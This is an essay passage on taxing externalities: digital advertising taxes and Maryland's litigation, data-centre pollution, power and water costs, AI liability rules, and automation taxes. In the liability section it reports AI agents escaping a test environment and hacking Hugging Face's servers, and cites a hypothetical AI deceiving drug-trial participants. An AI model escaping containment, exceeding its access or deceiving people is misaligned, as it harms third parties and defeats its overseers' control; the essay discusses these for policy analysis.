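Romer proposed taxing digital advertising anyway, and Free Press' *Local Laws Are 'Laboratories' for Taxing Big Tech* (2021) reports that he described it as a Pigouvian tax. He chose the rate to drive companies away from advertising, whereas Pigou's approach derives it from an estimate of harm. "This is a tax that we don't want tech firms to pay", he writes in *FAQs on Targeted Digital Ad Tax*, because he hopes they will charge subscriptions instead.

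He would tax revenue rather than profits because companies can move profits to low-tax countries on paper, while it is fairly clear where the people who saw an advertisement live. If 7 per cent of the Americans who see a company's advertisements live in New York, the state could tax 7 per cent of the company's American advertising revenue. His rates rise with revenue, from zero below $5 billion a year to a top rate of around 60 per cent for Google and Facebook on 2021 figures.

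Acemoglu and Johnson, in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, prefer a flat 50 per cent tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. Romer wants to shrink the largest companies, while Acemoglu and Johnson want every platform to give up the advertising model, because they think three smaller Facebooks competing for attention would do the same damage as one. They compare advertising-funded platforms to cigarettes and claim more damage to democracy than the 2020 experiments support. They cite Facebook's role in spreading hatred of the Rohingya in Myanmar, which is a serious case but weak evidence of the effect on a country with many other sources of news.

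### Would platforms change?

A tax on advertising revenue does not make a feed calmer as long as the platform keeps selling advertising. Suppose a platform could earn the following per user each year, after tax.

| | No tax | Tax of 10% | Tax of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising with a provocative feed | $100 | $90 | $50 |
| Advertising with a calm feed | $80 | $72 | $40 |
| Subscriptions | $60 | $60 | $60 |

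The provocative feed beats the calm one at every rate, because the tax takes the same share of both. The tax changes the company's behaviour only when it makes subscriptions more profitable, which in this example takes a rate above 40 per cent. Any lower rate just raises money. (It may discourage a few expensive ways of holding attention, but also spending on moderators whom the company employs to keep advertisers happy.)

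Romer's top rate would exceed that threshold, but a company deciding whether to abandon advertising would look at the average rate on all its advertising revenue. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that this would be 30 to 40 per cent for Google and Facebook under his scheme. Under their own flat tax, the average rate for a very large company would be close to 50 per cent, so their tax is more likely to make it abandon advertising.

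Companies could also keep both advertising and subscriptions. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2024) analyses a platform where some users see through advertisements and others don't. In the model, advertising leaves both groups worse off than subscriptions would, and the damage grows when the platform can move the sceptical users to a paid plan and advertise intensively to the rest. A tax can help. But the harm in the model is that people overestimate products and overpay for them, so the paper does not show that a tax would protect democracy.

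It is also unclear whether subscriptions would reduce the political harm. American cable news channels earn much of their income from subscribers' fees, and few people think they calm political debate. Subscriptions would also shut out people who can't or won't pay, including some who now get most of their news from a free feed. *‘You Will’* (2021), an economic model of the United States, suggests that this loss could be large. In that model, digital advertising raises consumers' welfare significantly by paying for free media, and the best combination of taxes and subsidies adds much less. Those taxes and subsidies correct an excess of badly aimed advertisements and a shortage of free media, not political harm.

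The case for a 50 per cent tax depends on two guesses, that the harm is large and that subscriptions would reduce it. A tax that only raised money could still do some good if the government spent the proceeds on local reporting, where the evidence of a public benefit is better.

### Maryland's tax

In 2021 Maryland became the first American state to tax digital advertising. Bill Ferguson, the state senator who drafted the plan, said that Romer had inspired it (Cox, 2020, *‘Better the Russian trolls help fund education’*), but Maryland's aim was to raise money for schools. The tax applies to companies with worldwide revenue of at least $100 million and rises from 2.5 per cent to 10 per cent of their digital advertising revenue in Maryland. The state has less than 2 per cent of the country's people, so a 10 per cent tax there would not make Facebook redesign its feed.

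Maryland expected its digital ad tax to raise about $250 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Maryland Tax Court Voids Digital Ad Tax*. The state had collected about $535.5 million in total by July 2026, Avalara (2026) reports, and had left the money unspent while the lawsuits continued.

A county court ruled against the tax in 2022, but Maryland's Supreme Court threw out that ruling in May 2023 because the companies should have gone through the tax authorities first (VATupdate's *Maryland Supreme Court Vacates Decision Invalidating Gross Receipts Tax* (2023)). In August 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a clause that stopped companies from showing the tax as a separate charge on customers' bills. On 14 August 2026, the state's Tax Court ruled against the tax itself in *Peacock TV, LLC v. Comptroller of Maryland* and two similar cases, and ordered refunds to Peacock,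 Apple and Google.

The judges found that the tax broke a federal law against singling out electronic commerce, because Maryland has no statewide tax on print, billboard or broadcast advertisements. They also objected to basing the rate on worldwide revenue. If two companies each sell $10 million of digital advertising in Maryland, one could owe $250,000 and the other $1 million, depending only on what they earn elsewhere. Maryland appealed in September, according to MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026). Illinois, Utah and Washington have passed similar laws, which are now in doubt according to TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026).

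The Tax Court suggested that a uniform sales tax on all advertising might have fared better. ITEP's *Taxing Advertising Would Modernize State Sales Tax Bases for the Information Age* estimates that the states without an advertising tax could together raise $16 billion to $27 billion a year by taxing either targeted advertising or all advertising at their ordinary sales tax rates. A tax on all advertising is simple and harder to challenge in court, but it would apply to local newspapers as well as Facebook, so it would not favour newspapers over Facebook.

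### Using the tax against critics

Governments have used advertising taxes to punish the press. In 1934 Huey Long's allies in Louisiana imposed a 2 per cent tax on the advertising revenue of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. Twelve of the 13 newspapers that had to pay it opposed Long. The US Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1936. Hungary introduced an advertising tax in 2014 with rates of up to 40 per cent, which fell most heavily on RTL, a television company whose news programmes criticised the government. Hungary cut the top rate to 5.3 per cent the next year under pressure from the European Commission, but the EU's highest court later held that charging rates that rose with revenue had not broken state aid rules.

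In both cases the government could single out its critics by choosing the threshold. This is a reason to prefer Acemoglu and Johnson's single rate to Romer's rising ones, though even a single rate needs a threshold. Acemoglu and Johnson propose a low one because they also want to discourage news organisations such as *The New York Times* from manipulating readers.

Exempting the press from a tax can itself violate the First Amendment. Maryland exempted companies engaged "primarily" in gathering or publishing news, but not those that mainly republish other people's work. The Tax Court held that this was unconstitutional, partly because officials would have to look at what a publication printed to decide whether it owed tax. It suggested exempting non-profit organisations instead, since many local news outlets are non-profits and officials can check non-profit status without reading what an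 outlet publishes.

A tax that fit the harm more closely would run into the same difficulty. A tax on the most damaging posts would give platforms a reason to make their feeds less inflammatory, which a tax on all advertising does not. But a government official would have to decide which political posts were damaging, including posts that criticised the government.

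## AI data centres: electricity bills, water and air pollution

AI models run in data centres, buildings full of computers that need electricity and often water for cooling. Meters record how much of each they use, so governments can charge for it without judging what the models write. American data centres used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 4.7 per cent of the national total, according to Smith, Hubbard and colleagues' *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026). They expect 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, within a range of 521 to 843. (One terawatt-hour supplies nearly 100,000 American homes for a year.) These figures cover all computing except cryptocurrency mining. Worldwide, data centres used nearly 2 per cent of all electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*.

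### Smoke from power stations and generators

Most of the air pollution from data centres comes from power stations, some hundreds of miles away. Like the coal smoke described earlier, it is an externality. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024; first circulated as *The Unpaid Toll*) gives data centres a share of each region's power station emissions equal to their share of its electricity use, then uses an EPA model to estimate the resulting illness and deaths. The latest version estimates about 430 early deaths in 2023 and a health cost of $6.7 billion, with a range of $5.0 billion to $8.3 billion. For 2028 it projects a cost of $11.7 billion if data centres grow slowly and $20.9 billion if they grow fast. The 2023 cost averages $47 per American household, but about seven times that in the worst-affected county. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia,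 where coal stations supply data centres in Virginia.

Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, made a similar estimate for 2025 that included climate damage. He found $4.6 billion of harm from air pollution and $20 billion from greenhouse gases, valuing the damage from carbon dioxide at about $190 a tonne. The total falls to $9.9 billion at $50 a tonne, and rises to $33.6 billion if the computers run harder than he assumed. About a quarter of the damage comes from cryptocurrency mining.

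Muller estimates a health cost of $18 per megawatt-hour, against $38 for Han and colleagues, partly because he counted only deaths while they also included illness. The EPA model they used also projects emissions based on the rules in force in May 2018, whereas Muller mostly used power stations' reported emissions for 2025, so his figure is probably the better guide to current pollution.

| Per megawatt-hour, 2025 | Total harm | Of which air pollution | Price businesses pay |
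|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | $66 | $8 | $106 |
| Virginia | $92 | $19 | $95 |
| Ohio | $129 | $31 | $116 |
| Iowa | $152 | $41 | $110 |
| United States | $98 | $18 | $134 |

Both studies use the average emissions of a region's power stations. This may understate the harm a new data centre does at first, because reactors and wind farms already run as much as they can, so gas or coal stations supply the extra power. Later, the harm depends on which new power stations companies build.

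Because the harm varies so much from place to place, companies could cheaply avoid some of it by moving computing between sites. Han and colleagues simulated this for one technology company's 13 American sites, assuming each could run at up to one and a half times its usual level. Choosing the sites and hours least harmful to health cut the estimated health cost by 26 per cent and the electricity bill by 2 per cent. Choosing only by electricity cost cut the bill by 5 per cent but raised the health cost.

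Technology companies reply that they sign contracts for new clean power, such as Microsoft's deal to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. If the plant would not have run otherwise, such a contract can offset carbon dioxide emissions, which do the same harm wherever they occur. It is less effective against smoke, since a wind farm in Texas does not clean the air for people downwind of a coal station in West Virginia. The contracts also cover only part of the growth in demand. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports that gas deals are multiplying, and Han and colleagues note that data centre demand is already delaying the closure of some coal stations.

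Data centres also keep diesel generators for blackouts. In 2023, the generators in Virginia emitted about 7 per cent of what their permits allowed, mostly during tests. Han and colleagues estimate that emissions at 10 per cent of the permitted level would cause 13 to 19 deaths a year and a health cost of $220 million to $300 million. A long regional blackout could raise that cost nearly tenfold.

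### Turbines that count as temporary

Connecting to the grid can take years, so some companies generate their own power. SpaceXAI runs its Colossus 2 data centre on gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, near the Tennessee border. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide around the site and found the most abnormal increase among 656 American urban locations. From the turbines' estimated emissions, it calculated that the fleet causes about 4.4 early deaths a year, valued at $49 million. The estimated number of deaths nearly doubles when the calculation uses a different study of how particles affect death rates. More than 80 per cent of the harm falls outside Mississippi, the state that authorised the turbines.

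Some of the fleet's turbines already have a catalytic filter, which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from their exhaust. The turbines without one produced 78 per cent of the fleet's electricity and about 98 per cent of its nitrogen oxides. Fitting filters to these turbines would prevent about 88 per cent of the deaths.

Whether the filter is worth its cost depends on how many years of harm the regulator counts, and whose. On a new turbine, the filter prevents harm worth about 1.5 to 1.6 times its cost over 30 years, but 0.18 times its cost in the first year. If Mississippi counts only harm to its own residents, the benefit stays below 0.3 times the cost even over 30 years. The state classes the turbines as mobile equipment with a planned stay of less than 12 months and does not require the filter. The EPA's January 2026 turbine rule also sets looser limits for turbines that stay up to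 24 months. Yet the company that leases out the turbines spreads their cost over 25 years and can move them to another site.

A tax on each tonne of nitrogen oxides, at the same rate in every state, would deal with both problems. The owner would pay wherever the turbine went, so they would have a reason to consider its whole working life. A tax on gas turbines themselves would be less useful, because their power is not necessarily dirtier than the grid's. Qiang and colleagues found that, with sulphur dioxide and soot also counted, the fleet did about as much harm per unit of electricity as the regional grid, which still includes coal.

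### Higher prices and new power lines

When data centres compete for scarce electricity, everyone else pays more for it. This is mostly a pecuniary externality, because power station owners receive what customers lose. The clearest case is PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC. It holds auctions to pay power stations for being available in a future year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four, Utility Dive reports. In the December 2025 auction, nearly all of the data centres' share came from ones not yet built. A price cap kept the latest price at $325 per megawatt-day, and without it the price would have been $554.72, according to Techstrong IT.

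These payments do not pass straight into household bills, because they are only a fraction of wholesale costs, which are only part of a bill (PJM, 2026).

When electricity supply cannot grow quickly, each new data centre also makes a blackout more likely for everyone, and its owner does not pay for real losses such as other people's spoiled food or lost work. Utility Dive reports that the capacity PJM bought fell short of its reserve target by about 210 megawatts for 2026–27 and 6,520 megawatts for 2027–28.

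Regulators decide who pays for new power lines. The industry argues that data centres can lower bills by spreading the fixed cost of the grid over more sales. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours and charges all customers the same rate. A data centre would buy another 2 billion kilowatt-hours.

| | Fixed costs a year | Kilowatt-hours sold | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
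|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | $1.0 billion | 10 billion | 10.0 cents |
| It needs $100 million a year of new lines | $1.1 billion | 12 billion | 9.2 cents |
| It needs $300 million a year of new lines | $1.3 billion | 12 billion | 10.8 cents |
| The utility builds the $100 million lines but the data centre never opens | $1.1 billion | 10 billion | 11.0 cents |

If the lines built only to serve the data centre cost $300 million, it pays about $217 million and other customers pay the rest. This is a transfer from those customers to the data centre, but it also encourages companies to build where connecting them is expensive. If the data centre never opens, the money spent on the lines is also wasted.

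### What has happened to household bills

The evidence up to 2024 fits the industry's argument fairly well. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate that between 2015 and 2024, each 10 per cent increase in a state's data centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4 per cent. A simple comparison of states could mislead, because companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The paper therefore uses the government's 1947 plan for interstate highways to help predict where data centres went, since fibre-optic cables tend to follow those roads and data centres tend to follow the cables.

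This works only if the highway plan affects today's electricity prices only through data centres, after accounting for population and GDP. That is hard to check, since highways also shaped where factories and suburbs grew. Simpler comparisons within states found almost no effect. Watten works for the Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies largely fund. The safer conclusion is that data centres did not raise average household prices much before 2025. USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill* reaches roughly the same conclusion for the country as a whole.

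Some studies have found exceptions to these averages. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, cites a Berkeley Lab study in which the PJM region did not follow the national pattern, and a Georgia Tech paper that found a small price rise in counties after their first data centre arrived. Watten and colleagues' data also end before June 2025, when the costs of PJM's recent auctions began to reach customers. According to Faivre and Cen, AEP Ohio, a utility in the PJM region, told households that month to expect a $27 increase in their bills, partly because of demand from data centres.

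In Virginia, the average customer of the utility Dominion is paying $11.24 a month more in 2026. Augusta Free Press' *Growth in data centers will push your electric bills higher* attributes the increase to data centres, but the timing alone does not show that they caused it. E3's *What Dominion’s Residential Rates Would Have Been Without Data Centers* (2026) describes an earlier E3 analysis, sponsored by the data centre company CloudHQ, in which large customers on Dominion's new tariff usually paid more than they cost to serve. But Virginia's legislative auditor warned in 2024 that data centres could raise future household bills unless the state changed how it sets rates, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026).

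The auditor also found that data centres bring in local tax revenue. That revenue partly compensates people who live with the noise and construction, but families downwind in another state get none of it.

### Water

American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, mostly for cooling, according to *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). That is about as much as 600,000 Americans use at home. Generating the data centres' electricity consumed another 800 billion litres. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' water consumption worldwide to more than double to 1,200 billion litres by 2030, according to *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026).

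The social cost of a litre of water, unlike that of a tonne of carbon dioxide, depends on where and when it is used. Where rain is plentiful and the operator pays the full cost of treatment and pipes, evaporating a litre may harm nobody. In a dry valley, the same litre may come out of a farmer's well or a river that fish need. Water companies usually charge for treatment and pipes but leave this scarcity unpriced. Data centres need the most cooling on hot days, when gardens and farms also need water. Faivre and Cen cite reports that changes in water pressure near data centres interrupted residents' supply.

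Charging data centres only for water could increase air pollution. Evaporative cooling uses less electricity than dry cooling, so a data centre that switches to dry cooling to avoid a water charge usually needs more power. In a wet region with coal-fired electricity, the extra pollution would probably outweigh the benefit of saving water.

### What GDP counts first

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported servers. Statisticians count the $10 billion as investment and subtract the $6 billion of imports, so the project contributes $4 billion to GDP while it goes up. Once the data centre opens, its sales of computing add more. GDP doesn't subtract the wear on the servers, even though Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers last only about five years. (Net domestic product, a less familiar figure in the national accounts, does.)

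Data centres pollute only once their computers are running, and GDP mostly leaves out the harm, as it does with coal power. If households pay more for the same electricity, inflation-adjusted GDP doesn't change.

In Muller's comparison, the $24.6 billion of damage equals about 5 per cent of the $544 billion that data processing and hosting contributed to GDP in 2024. Coal power's damage in 2002, by contrast, was 2.2 times its value added. In North Dakota, the damage from data centres is 5.5 times their value added, but this probably reflects where companies record their output as much as it reflects pollution. California has 37 per cent of the industry's GDP but 2 per cent of the damage. Subtracting this pollution from both the power stations' value added and the data centres' would count it twice.

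Muller assumes that AI uses 15 per cent of data centres' electricity, which puts its share of the pollution damage at $3.7 billion a year. That is about 2 per cent of the $172 billion that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate American users gain from generative AI. AI's share will probably grow, since Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to make up nearly 40 per cent of all servers in 2030. Even so, pollution from electricity is a weak argument against AI as a whole, though a much better one for filters and cleaner power.

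### Ohio's tariff

A tariff that Ohio's regulators approved in 2025 requires large new data centres in AEP Ohio's area to pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This protects other customers from bearing the cost if the utility builds lines for a data centre that never opens (the last row of the table above). It also makes reserving capacity in several places and building in only one expensive. After the tariff took effect, requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many of the earlier ones were speculative.

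The tariff covers wires but not power stations, so it does not address prices in PJM's auctions. PJM's market monitor has proposed a separate auction for data centres, which would make them pay more of the cost of new capacity. The tariff also doesn't charge for air pollution or water use, and it gives companies little reason to save electricity, because a company that has paid for 85 megawatts pays the same tariff whether it uses 40 or 80. It could increase air pollution if companies avoid it by installing their own gas turbines.

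### Virginia's tax and its tax exemption

*Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Virginia's legislature approved the first statewide American tax tied specifically to data centres' electricity use. The tax is too recent to have shown any effect on where companies build or how much power they use. Electricity use is a rough guide to smoke and carbon dioxide, but the tax doesn't distinguish between solar and coal power. *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026) reports that the tax is also capped, so using more electricity beyond the cap adds no tax. Bornstein and Bedi cite an earlier proposal for a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, about half of Muller's average estimate of the harm.

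Virginia kept its tax exemption for data centres, which has the opposite effect to a charge. Lawmakers had argued over whether ending it early would damage the state's reputation with business (Khalil, 2026, *Virginia's business reputation at the center of state budget impasse*). Faivre and Cen report that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their incentives or attach conditions to them. Ending an exemption removes a subsidy, but it doesn't charge for any particular harm. If the exemption covers equipment, ending it raises the price of all of it, including efficient new servers.

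A state that acts alone may also drive data centres elsewhere. On Muller's figures, moving a data centre from Virginia to Ohio would increase the harm from its electricity by 40 per cent, while moving it to Oregon would reduce that harm by more than a quarter.

### Trading permits for computing

Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system for AI computing, which no government has adopted. Companies that need less computation to run their models could sell spare permits to companies that need more. Bornstein and Bedi hope this would reduce emissions and help universities and small companies, which cannot afford as many chips as the largest AI companies.

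Such a scheme would reward efficient software, but computation is a poor measure of harm. The same calculation does more than twice as much damage when it runs on Iowa's electricity as on Oregon's. The total could also keep growing if officials give companies more permits as they answer more queries, just as many carbon markets give factories more free permits when they produce more. Google has cut its emissions per AI query by a factor of more than 30, according to Bornstein and Bedi, but total emissions from AI are still rising because people use it so much more.

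A cap on power stations' emissions would be more direct, since it would cover electricity for every use and reward clean power as well as efficient software. The European Union already has one for carbon dioxide, so a separate cap on AI computing there would mostly free up permits for other firms.

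## AI companies: liability for accidents and taxes on automation

Unlike a data centre's electricity use, the chance that an AI model will help somebody build a weapon or shut down a hospital's computers cannot be read from a meter. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, therefore wants AI companies to pay through tort law, which compensates people for harm, rather than through a tax on risk. For carbon dioxide he prefers a tax, because economists can estimate the harm of a tonne but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne. AI may also put people out of work without any accident, and some economists want to tax companies for that.

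### Harm larger than the company

Suppose an AI company is worth $10 billion and its new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But if the disaster happens, the victims can collect at most $10 billion, so the company's expected liability is only $10 million. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause.

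Suppose better monitoring costs $100 million and halves the risk. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm but reduce the company's expected liability by only $5 million, so the company would have no financial reason to buy it.

| | Most that victims can collect | Expected liability | Gain to company and insurer from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company worth $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million |
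| The same company with $50 billion of insurance | $60 billion | $60 million | $30 million |
| Company worth $500 billion | $500 billion | $500 million | $250 million |

Only the largest company in the table would pay for the monitoring. Even a large company could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, much as tanker owners used shell companies. Claims can far exceed a company's means. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* reports that Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, went bankrupt facing at least $40 trillion of potential claims, more than the United States produces in a year.

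### Charging for near misses

Under American law, someone injured by an AI system usually has to prove negligence, which means identifying a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil explains that courts would not count refraining from building the system as such a precaution. He proposes strict liability, which courts already apply to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. The company would then pay for the harm even if it had been careful. Weil thinks strict liability would also encourage companies to invent new safety methods, whereas negligence requires only established ones.

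He would also require companies to buy insurance, and the more dangerous a model's capabilities, the more cover its company would need. A company that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough money to insure itself could not release the model. Companies would therefore pay for risk before any accident, but as the table shows, even $50 billion of cover leaves most of a $1 trillion risk uncharged.

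Weil proposes using punitive damages to charge AI companies for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident could have been far worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives 100 people into taking part, causing each of them $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury decides that releasing the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

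In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives a general formula for one victim's extra damages:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, which is $2 billion in the example. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total expected harm that the company could pay for, so each participant gets a hundredth of N. EP measures how much precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of EP across all the injuries. Without the ratio of EP to EA, a company could save money by preventing small, embarrassing accidents while leaving the risk of catastrophe as high as before.

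The drug trial example works only if the small accident was certain to happen. If the chance was 1 in 10, the company would owe $2 billion after an accident but expect to pay only $200 million. The formula can correct for this, because the expected value of CT falls from $10 million to $1 million and the extra damages rise to $20 billion. But a company worth $10 billion can't pay $20 billion, so it is judgment-proof again. Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, which would leave out the correction. He accepts that his scheme works badly when near misses are rare.

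Someone also has to estimate the risk, given here as 0.2 per cent. If the true risk was 0.02 per cent, the extra damages should be a tenth as large. Weil replies that any safety rule involves such a guess, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That knowledge is of limited help, because he also wants juries to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it before release. The accident can show them which dangers to examine but shouldn't change the odds they assign.

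American courts are unlikely to adopt the scheme on their own. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. The punitive damages in the example are also 200 times the actual harm, whereas the Supreme Court limited Exxon's to the amount it owed in compensation. Weil thinks the scheme is more likely to come through legislation.

### Causation, insurance and lost innovation

An AI system may leave better evidence of what it did than a chimney does, but lawsuits would still not cover some harms. In Weil's example, Meta gives away a model, Chinese companies learn from it, and OpenAI rushes out an unsafe product to stay ahead of them. Weil concedes that no court would hold Meta liable. The law also gives voters no right to sue over political disinformation.

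Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. A patient may already have health insurance that pays for an injury. If the developer of a medical AI must also insure against that injury and raises its prices to cover the premium, the patient pays for insurance twice. The objection is strong for ordinary injuries but weaker for a catastrophe, since few people have policies that would cover one.

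*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) raises a third worry about strict liability, which is that it could discourage innovation. Weil answers that it discourages only products whose risks exceed their benefits, but that is not quite right, because innovators usually keep only part of the benefit. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion to the world and does $20 billion of harm, but its maker earns $10 billion from it. If the maker had to pay for all the harm, it would not release the model. Weil would subsidise such models, though officials would have to identify them.

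Liability may also discourage AI companies from looking for risks in their models, because a company that studies how its model might fail creates evidence for future plaintiffs. Society relies heavily on these companies to find such risks. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls tort liability "actively perverse" in certain respects and wants government or independent experts to examine the risks in advance.

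*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting AI companies from lawsuits over customers' misuse if they obtain a safety certificate from a private body that the government oversees. Victims would then bear any harm the certifiers failed to prevent. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) objects that developers would choose their own auditors, whereas an insurer has its own money at stake.

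### Nuclear power's cap and pool

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American nuclear operators must pay for an accident. Each reactor carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's roughly 95 reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The total is about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any harm beyond that.

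The pool gives each owner a reason to care how safely the others operate, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the industry set up its own inspection body. The cap, however, weakens the incentive to operate safely. In the $1 trillion example, a $16 billion limit would reduce expected liability to $16 million, however rich the company was. Weil considers this tolerable for reactors because regulators know how to make them safe. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI safe, so a company under such a cap would have little reason to take care and no reliable rules to follow.

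A government could adopt the pool without the cap. If ten AI companies each had to contribute up to $50 billion after any disaster, victims could collect up to $500 billion. Each company would then have good reason to demand the others' safety records. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard safety documentation for AI developers, partly because poor records make it hard to establish who is liable.

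### The law at the end of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November under state laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

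The complaint also says that other organisations should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. That cost is defensive spending, like the air filters the factory's neighbours bought.

The break-in resembles the near misses Weil has in mind, because agents with the same skills might have attacked a power grid. But California is asking a court to order safer practices, impose civil penalties and take any profits from the risky conduct, not to award damages based on what might have happened. Profits are a poor measure of harm here, since a failed test may have earned OpenAI nothing.

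The European Union's revised product liability directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable, even if it was not at fault, when a defect causes death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The victim must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume either when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt, which protects the volunteers described earlier. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim and the agents were not yet on sale as a product.

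A second European proposal, the AI liability directive of 2022, would have made it easier to sue over negligent use of AI, including in discrimination cases that product liability does not cover. Companies would have had to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and courts could sometimes have presumed that the company's fault led to the harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

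American bills differ on whether to expand or limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish certain information about those tools. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has published a template for state legislatures. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophes.

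### Layoffs and lost customers

A company that replaces workers with AI may also harm other companies by reducing their customers' income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this effect in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, and one replaces a worker who earns $100,000 with AI that costs $30,000, saving $70,000. The worker recovers 30 per cent of her income through a new job or benefits, which leaves her $70,000 worse off. She would have spent half of that on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses $35,000 of sales, but the firm that dismissed her loses only $3,500 and its nine rivals lose the rest.

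Suppose the cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to automate to $100,000 for the hardest. Each firm automates jobs until that cost reaches $66,500, which is its saving per job minus its own lost sales, and so automates 66.5 per cent of its jobs. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the sales lost by all ten and stop at 35 per cent. Their profits would then be nearly $5,000 higher for every job they started with.

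Firms would find it hard to keep an agreement to limit automation, because each gains by automating more whatever the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that rivals lose, which is $31,500 in this example. The tax brings automation down to 35 per cent. If displaced workers recovered 80 per cent of their income, the right tax would be only $9,000, and if their new jobs paid more than the old ones, the right policy would be to subsidise automation. A monopolist needs no such tax, because it bears all the lost sales itself.

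In the model, a universal basic income would not change how much firms automate, because they receive the extra spending whether or not they replace the next worker. A tax on profits wouldn't change it either, because it takes the same share of profit at every level of automation, just as an advertising tax takes the same share from a feed however provocative it is.

### Whether the lost sales are a real cost

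When a firm causes its rivals to lose customers, the harm is normally a pecuniary externality, and much of the effect in this model seems to be one too. The firms make the same quantity of goods however many jobs they automate, so lower spending only lowers the price. Sellers lose money, but buyers get the same goods for less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the result a deadweight loss because they add up money incomes without counting the benefit of lower prices. They acknowledge this omission in an extension where AI also raises output.

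While displaced workers are unemployed, society loses what they would have produced in other jobs. Many also suffer in ways that output doesn't measure. Whether they find work depends partly on total spending in the economy, which central banks and governments can influence.

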